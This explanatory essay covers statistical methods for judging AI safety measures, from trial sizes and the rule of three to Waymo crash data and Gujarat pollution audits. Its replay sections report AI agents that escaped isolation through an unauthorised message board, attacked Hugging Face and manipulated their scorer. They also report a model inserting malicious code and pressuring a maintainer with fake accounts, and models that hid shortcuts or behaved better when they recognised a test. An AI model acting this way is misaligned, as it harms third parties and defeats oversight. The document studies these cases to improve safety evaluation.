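Suppose 5% of engineering teams have a serious incident with an AI agent each year, and a safeguard might cut that to 3%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of teams needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

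where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two incident rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 0.05 and 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 teams per arm. The researcher would expect 75 teams with incidents in one arm and 45 in the other.

Small effects and rare incidents require large trials because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two incident rates. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 teams per arm, and detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.3% takes about 15,600.

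The formula treats every team as independent, but teams in one company share managers, tools and habits. The intra-company correlation measures how alike they are, from 0, when colleagues resemble each other no more than strangers, to 1, when every team in a company has the same result. If the trial assigns whole companies to one arm or the other, the researcher has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

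where *m* is the number of teams per company and *ρ* is the correlation. With 20 teams per company and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The trial now needs about 2,900 teams per arm, from nearly 150 companies.

Recruiting more teams from the same companies soon adds little information. If the outcomes of teams in the same company have a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 teams from one company provide about as much information as 20 independent teams.

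### Why six companies are too few

Only a few companies build the most capable models. Suppose a regulator persuades six of them to accept a lottery that assigns embedded evaluators to three. A permutation test suits such a small trial because it relies only on the lottery being random. If the evaluators made no difference, each company would have had the same number of incidents in either group. The researcher can therefore calculate the result for every possible lottery draw and see how unusual the actual result is.

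There are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. In the best possible outcome, the three companies with evaluators have the three lowest incident counts. If evaluation had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that result and a 1 in 20 chance that the evaluated companies did worst. A two-sided test counts both, because evaluation could also do harm, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers conventionally require 0.05 or lower. The result would miss that threshold even if evaluators eliminated every incident at all three companies, and watching the same six companies for longer would not lower the smallest possible p-value.

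Pairing similar companies before assigning them raises the smallest possible p-value. With six companies in three pairs and a coin toss for each pair, there are only eight possible assignments, so the p-value can't go below 0.25. Splitting eight companies four and four, without pairing, would allow 70 assignments and a minimum of about 0.03, but only if every evaluated company did better than every unevaluated one. Other statistical tests can give smaller p-values for six companies, but they rely on assumptions about how incidents vary between companies, and six companies are too few to check those assumptions.

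### What researchers can randomise instead

Six companies are too few, but they run a great many agent sessions. Suppose an agent deletes something it shouldn't in two of every 1,000 sessions, and an approval prompt might halve that. Detecting the difference takes about 23,500 sessions with the prompt and as many without it. A company with 5,000 sessions a day would have enough in about ten days. However, an engineer who gets a prompt in the morning may be more careful all afternoon, including in sessions without one, and that shrinks the measured difference. Assigning engineers instead of sessions to the two groups avoids this but requires a larger sample.

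Teams in the same company tend to be alike, which increases the number of teams a trial needs. Assigning teams within each company also avoids most of that increase, because every company then has teams in both arms. The number needed falls from 2,900 teams per arm back to about 1,500. Few companies have 3,000 teams, but a developer that sells agents to businesses could run the trial across its customers.

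Researchers can randomise the evaluators too. An experiment in Gujarat, India, randomised the rules for choosing and paying the auditors of polluting factories. For AI, approved evaluators could draw models by lot. If some evaluators consistently report more problems than others, the lottery would let researchers tell whether those evaluators are stricter or happened to get worse models. Researchers could also test whether findings reduce harm by comparing companies that drew strict evaluators with companies that didn't. If the companies with strict evaluators later have fewer incidents, those evaluators probably helped, though perhaps through informal advice rather than their reports.

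The timing of checks may be the most practical thing for a frontier developer to randomize. If a single company randomly picks six months out of twelve for unannounced checks, there are 924 possible schedules, so a permutation test could in principle give a p-value as low as 0.002. The months should be far enough apart for the effect of one check to fade before the next. If they aren't, the researcher should use longer blocks.

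These experiments answer narrower questions than the one about six companies. Randomising the month of a check shows whether staff behave better in months with checks, but it can't show what the company would be like if evaluators never came, because everyone there knows one might come.

### Spillovers between companies

All of these designs assume that a safeguard at one company doesn't affect another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a strategy that depends on such effects. He wants other developers to copy Anthropic's safety practices, and says that recruits help by telling the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. If he is right, a successful safeguard will spread to the comparison group and seem less effective than it is. Suppose independent evaluation cuts incidents from six to four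 at the companies that have it, and the other companies copy enough of the improvements to get from six to five. The comparison shows a reduction of one, even though evaluation prevented two incidents at the evaluated companies and one at the others.

Displacement pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose two groups of developers each have 100 incidents a year in which criminals use an agent to break into computers. One group introduces an action limit that stops 30 of them, but the criminals behind 20 of those switch to developers in the other group. The first group now has 70 incidents and the second has 120. A researcher who compares them will conclude that the limit prevented 50 incidents, even though the total fell by only ten.

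If the 20 criminals switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's limits, the comparison group stays at 100 and the apparent benefit is 30, still three times the real one. No comparison between developers can reveal this, because it omits break-ins that used the open-weight model. The researcher needs a count of break-ins based on data from victims, whichever model the criminals used. Displacement matters much less for accidents, since an engineer whose agent almost deleted a database by mistake has no reason to have another agent delete it.

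Where there are many companies, a two-stage lottery can measure spillovers directly. The first lottery decides whether 80% or 20% of the companies in each industry will get the safeguard, and the second picks the companies. If companies without the safeguard have fewer incidents in the 80% industries than in the 20% industries, the benefits have spread to them. If they have more, the harm has probably moved to them.

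Even the direction of the spillover between countries is disputed. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a safeguard that slows one developer could soon give a less careful one the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US has about nine times China's computing power for AI and could slow down while losing little or none of its lead. These arguments concern mechanisms and don't measure how much development has actually moved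 between countries.

### When a forecasting model is the only comparison

To study a single decision by one company, researchers can use a simulation in place of a comparison group. They run a model of AI progress with and without the decision and compare the results. Anthropic's training delay is a recent example. The delay is neither an evaluation nor an action limit, but working out what would have happened without it is an extreme case of the same problem.

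On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave an estimate of the effect from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's modelling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

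The estimate counts a six-week delay as a loss of only a few days mainly because it assumes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. In a simplified calculation (not the group's own), if the postponed model would have made research 20% faster, going without it for 42 days loses 42 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 7 days of progress. A loss of two to three days corresponds to a model that makes research only about 5% to 8% faster. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up work on its successors.

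The AI Futures Project recently underestimated how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this implies that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large a probability below 4%. They could not firmly establish why their forecast was off. If new models help research more than the simulation assumes, going six weeks without one will delay research by more than three days.

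The dates such models produce also depend heavily on single assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model and notes that changing one of them could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result will hold up in real use. That change alone moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

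The estimated delay is probably more reliable than the dates, because an error that moves both runs by the same amount cancels out. For the same reason, the model's ranking of policies deserves more trust than its exact figures. Lifland reports that if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for research that improves AI capabilities, throughout the period of rapid automation, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These results broadly agree with Lifland's, but they come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they check the calculation but not its assumptions.

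A median can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the postponed model will itself be the first dangerous one, in which case the delay gains the full 42 days. Otherwise it gains two days, because later models catch up. The median gain is two days, but the average is six. Someone deciding whether such a delay is worthwhile needs the whole distribution.

Besides postponing a training run, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). An estimate for the training delay alone leaves out any slowdown from losing those people. Six weeks is also a minimum, because Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for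 latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Rivals could make the effect much smaller or much larger. Delaying Anthropic doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities if another developer reaches them first, but it slows the whole industry if others follow its example. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that a company would end if nobody joined it. Most of the benefit of such a pause would come from other companies' reactions, which a simulation of one company's research can't predict.

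Days of delay are only a proxy for harm, and Anthropic's stated reason for waiting was to improve security and alignment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures also depend on assumptions, including how much a given amount of computing power improves safety. But they show how a policy could prevent a great deal of harm without delaying dangerous capabilities at all.

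Forecasters could make part of the two-to-three-day estimate testable by publishing a prediction of the model's capabilities before pretraining starts in January. If research continued at nearly full speed during the delay, the postponed model should benefit from almost six weeks of better methods and be more capable than one trained on the original schedule. If it only matched the forecast for the original schedule, that would suggest the delay set progress back by much more than three days. One model isn't enough to test the estimate, because capabilities vary between training runs, but a series of such predictions would show whether the simulation can substitute for a comparison group.

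## Drawing conclusions when serious accidents are rare

Trials and comparison groups work best for incidents that happen every week, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. The accidents people fear most from AI, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers, may not happen at any company for years, so a long stretch without one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The rule of three

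Suppose the chance of a catastrophe at one company in one year is *p*, and *n* company-years pass without one. Five companies operating for two years make ten company-years. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in one company-year is 1 − *p*, so the chance of avoiding one in all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

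(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical studies. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 gives a 90% bound.

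For ten company-years without a catastrophe, the approximation gives an upper bound of 30% a year and the exact formula gives 26%, so the record rules out only higher risks. If the true risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 35% chance of ten company-years without a catastrophe. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year takes about 300 such company-years, or 50 years for six companies. If one catastrophe happens in that time, the 3 in the approximation becomes 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 470 company-years.

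Small samples are enough only when the risk being tested is large. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment with it and none of them loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. An upper bound of 31% would be far too high to be reassuring if the outcome were a catastrophe.

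The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. In the same way, ten company-years without a serious accident don't show that the yearly risk is 26%, because they are also consistent with a risk of one in a million.

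The rule also doesn't show whether a safeguard contributed to the clean record. Testing that requires a comparison, which needs far more data. Showing that evaluation halves a yearly risk of 1% would take about 4,700 company-years with evaluators and another 4,700 without, according to the sample-size formula for trials.

### When a clean record means even less

The rule of three assumes that every company-year carries the same risk and that outcomes are independent, so an accident at one company doesn't make one at another more likely. Both assumptions are probably false for AI companies. They train their models in similar ways and hire from one another, so a flaw in a common method could cause accidents at several of them at once. In the extreme case, either all five companies would have an accident in a given year or none would. Ten company-years would then amount to two independent observations,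 and the upper bound would rise from 26% to 78%.

The risk also changes as models become more capable. Suppose a company's yearly risk doubles with each new model, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The company still has a 72% chance of getting through those five years without an accident, and its risk in the sixth year is 32%.

Finally, some accidents may go unnoticed. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. A disabled hospital is hard to miss, but a company could easily overlook an agent that copied confidential files. If the company would notice only half of such cases, the upper bound doubles.

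### How many miles a driverless car needs

Researchers have worked on the same problem for self-driving cars for a decade. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to cover without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

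Deaths would occur eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed for more realistic tests.

| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

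Measuring the injury rate takes about a seventieth of the miles needed to measure the death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and known, when deaths per mile had fallen by more than a third since 1994 and many injuries never reach the official statistics. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

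The estimate of how long this would take is out of date because fleets have grown far beyond the hypothetical 100 cars. When the driverless taxi company Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that at that pace the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone behind the wheel, almost RAND's minimum. But that minimum applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

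The number of miles needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for detecting a 20% improvement. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer. Similarly, a safeguard that nearly eliminates accidents is much easier to confirm than one that prevents a fifth of them.

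### What the newest comparison found

Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions for all 271.3 million miles in five cities.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
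| An injured pedestrian | about 93 | about 7 | 93% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The last row shows that a few events can be enough to draw a conclusion when the difference is large. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% due to chance, but either would be a great improvement. The human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty than chance, and its size depends on several disputed choices.

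Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas about a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

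In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, removed the self-driving crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. This left 22% of 736 crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher.

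Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar written standard, and it classed 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's own count rose in proportion, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 60%. That would still support the conclusion that Waymo crashes less, but the exact figure depends on who reads the reports.

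Driverless cars also spend much of their time with nobody inside to injure. Jang compared crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars, but in 44% when the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, though this estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in speed and route. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the benefit.

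People also disagree about which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* asks whether beating that average is the right standard. Waymo defends it as a measure of how its cars change the status quo, and points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The right benchmark depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. If they would have driven themselves home from a bar, the average driver is too careful to represent them, though still too easy to beat as a general standard. If they would have taken a taxi, the best comparison would be with taxi drivers, for whom Waymo found no suitable public data.

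Location matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so using the wrong city's benchmark could create or hide a threefold difference. Waymo's published comparison also excludes freeways, so its results may not apply there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways.

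Waymo did much of this research itself. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but pointed out that the data were available to anyone. The IIHS study has since provided some outside analysis. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for other operators, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Companies that run AI agents would likewise have to publish their incidents and the number of actions their agents take before anyone could make a comparison like Waymo's.

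### Proxy measures and near misses

When a harm is too rare to count, researchers often count something more common instead. These proxy measures include near misses, such as when an engineer blocks a command to delete a live database just before it runs. A proxy is useful if a safeguard that reduces it also reduces the harm by a similar proportion.

In Waymo's case, injury crashes would have been a fairly good proxy for serious ones. Injury crashes fell by 82% and serious crashes by 95%, so a researcher who relied on injury crashes alone would have underestimated the benefit. But researchers could only know this by counting the serious crashes too.

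Other proxies for severity work badly even in the same data. Towing is a poor one because fleet operators send a truck for any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the self-driving vehicle was more often the stationary one that another vehicle hit. If any tow makes a crash severe, backing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. If only a tow for the other vehicle counts, the driverless vehicles have no severe backing crashes.

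A proxy can predict a harm accurately and still fail as a test of a safeguard. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports results for 1,498 patients whose irregular beats had decreased on one of two drugs. The researchers randomly assigned them to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats that predicted death.

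Near misses with AI agents could mislead in a similar way. Suppose a company records 1,000 near misses a year. In 990 of them the agent misunderstood an instruction, and in ten it tried to get around a restriction. If only attempts to get around restrictions ever lead to a catastrophe, an approval prompt that eliminates 600 misunderstandings will cut near misses by 60% without changing the risk of catastrophe.

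A safeguard can also make the proxy harder to observe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured progress by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated the improvement, and the remaining shortcuts were harder to find. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, companies may record fewer near misses if a regulator fines them for each one they record.

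Even when near misses are reported honestly, the counts are hard to compare. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined reports of self-driving incidents from a public database with miles driven in California. The number of reports rose slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell, though chance could explain either trend. The average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is hard to compare with the rate for human drivers, roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the database includes near misses and software faults, which human drivers would never report to the police, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

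One way to check a proxy is to measure outcomes at several levels of severity. For an agent with access to a database, these could be attempted deletions, completed deletions, and deletions the company could not reverse from a backup. If a safeguard cuts attempts by 60% but completed deletions by only 20%, using attempts as the proxy probably overstates the benefit. The most severe outcome may still be too rare to measure, so evaluators would have to extrapolate the safeguard's effect on it from the less severe outcomes.

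### Replaying the break-in at Hugging Face

A single accident provides little evidence of how often accidents happen, but an incident replay can help investigators identify which safeguards would have prevented it. A replay can involve rerunning the incident or only re-examining the record.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept working together after they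 had found the test's answers, and had turned to manipulating the system that would score them.

We can go back through the timeline of the attack and ask whether a better outside evaluation would have prevented it, without running a new experiment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that one-off tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Adding a final test would not have prevented the attack, which had already happened by then.

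Apollo gives reasons to expect the same result in other cases. Some of the worst accidents may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and testing the model alone can't show whether anyone is watching the agents. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

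Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument about timing holds regardless, but it shows only that one kind of evaluation would have failed. To prevent the attack, an embedded evaluator would have had to notice the message board in time and persuade OpenAI to stop the test. The agents were communicating before they attacked, so there was a warning sign to notice. An automated monitor for unauthorised communication might also have caught it, without an outside evaluator.

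Replaying accidents also makes safeguards that usually work look less effective than they are. If tests of finished models had prevented five accidents and missed a sixth, investigators could replay only the sixth and might conclude that the tests were useless. They should therefore also look for near misses, in which a safeguard prevented an accident.

### Rerunning the UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was able to rerun an incident from its own testing. On July 28, 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI then reviewed 122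 runs of seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The model may have attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. If so, telling it clearly that the target was real should have prevented the attack. AISI tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall.

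This is strong evidence against relying on a clearer briefing as a safeguard in that scenario. In the replays in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, however, a note stating a hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. The two results came from different notes, models and tasks, so neither shows what a warning will do in general.

When AISI separately asked the model about attacking such a target, the model often said that this would be harmful. A tester who relied on those answers to predict the model's behaviour would have been badly misled.

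Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. They may be safer, or they may behave better when a situation looks like a test. To separate these explanations, researchers would need replays that the models can't distinguish from real work.

A replay makes a rare harm easier to study because it starts from the circumstances in which the harm occurred. The overall risk is the chance that those circumstances arise multiplied by the chance of harm once they do, and a replay measures only the second. Suppose an agent attacks in 30% of replays, but in none of 60 runs with a safeguard added. By the rule of three, the attack rate in that scenario is now below about 5%, a clear improvement. But all 60 runs test the same scenario, so they provide little evidence about an accident that starts another way.

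### Hindsight and blind coding

People who investigate an accident already know how it ended, which makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave anaesthetists descriptions of medical cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that judged the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

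The same bias can make a proposed safeguard look better than it is. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the message board might have been one of hundreds of oddities in the logs, most of them harmless. Knowing about the attack makes it easy to assume that any competent monitor would have reacted to the board.

Blind coding reduces this bias by hiding the outcome from the people who judge the evidence. A researcher could collect 20 records of agent activity that led to an incident and 80 similar records that didn't, and cut each one off just before the safeguard would have had to act. Reviewers then decide which agents they would have stopped. If they stop the agents in 12 of the 20 incident records and 20 of the 80 harmless ones, the miss rate is 40% and the false-block rate is 25%. Reviewers who knew the outcomes might have claimed they would stop 18 of the 20. The harmless records are needed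 to measure the false-block rate. At least two people should judge each record independently, because frequent disagreement would mean that the criteria are too vague.

The researcher also has to remove clues about who wrote the record or whom it concerns. Jang's language model judged crashes from descriptions written by the self-driving vehicles' operators. Data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the self-driving vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to how the operators framed events. In a separate test of whether crashes were reportable, changing the operator's name changed the model's judgement in 14% of cases, even though its instructions made the name irrelevant.

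Blind coding can't recover facts that the record leaves out. Of 512 crashes in which the structured data named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, and in 237 of those the written description never mentioned the police. Reviewers of AI incidents should work from complete logs where possible, since a company's summary may omit details that affect how an incident is coded.

The outcomes of famous incidents are the hardest to hide from reviewers, because anyone who has read about Hugging Face will recognise a message board with 1,200 agents on it. Researchers can change the identifying details or recruit people who don't follow AI news, but collecting judgements before anyone knows the outcome is safer. A company could ask reviewers to rate a random sample of agent activity each week and store their ratings. If an accident follows, investigators can check whether any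 reviewers who saw the early signs had rated them as alarming.

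## What field experiments on audits and inspections found in other industries

Pollution, workplace injuries and unsafe clinics are common enough that researchers have been able to test whether audits and inspections reduce them. Results range from large improvements to almost none. The differences offer clues about who should employ the auditor, which sites to visit and what has to happen when a site fails an inspection or audit.

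### Factories that paid their own auditors

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to get an outside audit every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Under the rules' safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet auditors, factories and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably making up at least some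 of their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then sued to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed up, but they lost.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of the factories under a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

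Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, typically ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

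### How much the auditors were hiding

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of factories under the old system, without having told the auditors that they might. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found 59% of the factories above the limit and only 19% in that band. If factories had been cutting their emissions just enough to comply, the engineers would have found the same cluster just below the limit.

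Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backcheck readings were within the limit, but the auditors reported about 85%. This means that about 44 of every 100 readings broke the limit, and the auditors falsely reported about 29 of those as compliant. They truthfully reported only about 35% of violations, far below the 90% assumed in the earlier invented example of an AI evaluation.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The chance of a truthful report rose to about 86%. The chances before and after the change are approximate because they ignore clean readings that auditors reported as violations. If the other steps between a violation and a fix had stayed the same, this change would have made the audits about two and a half times as effective.

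In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors moving to the new system can't explain the improvement. The reform didn't end the cheating. For airborne particles, 39% of audit readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

### Whether the factories became cleaner

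About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. A standard deviation describes how widely readings vary, and these varied a lot. For one measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a case study from a research network to which the researchers belong, reports an overall reduction of 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

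The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the control group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 0.5% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% shrank it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the factories also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. That is a good reason to keep the readings in the data, but the result could have been quite different if the lottery had put two or three of these factories in the other group. At most 236 of the 473 factories contributed to the pollution estimate, because the researchers left out those that were also in a separate trial of extra inspections, which could have affected the comparison.

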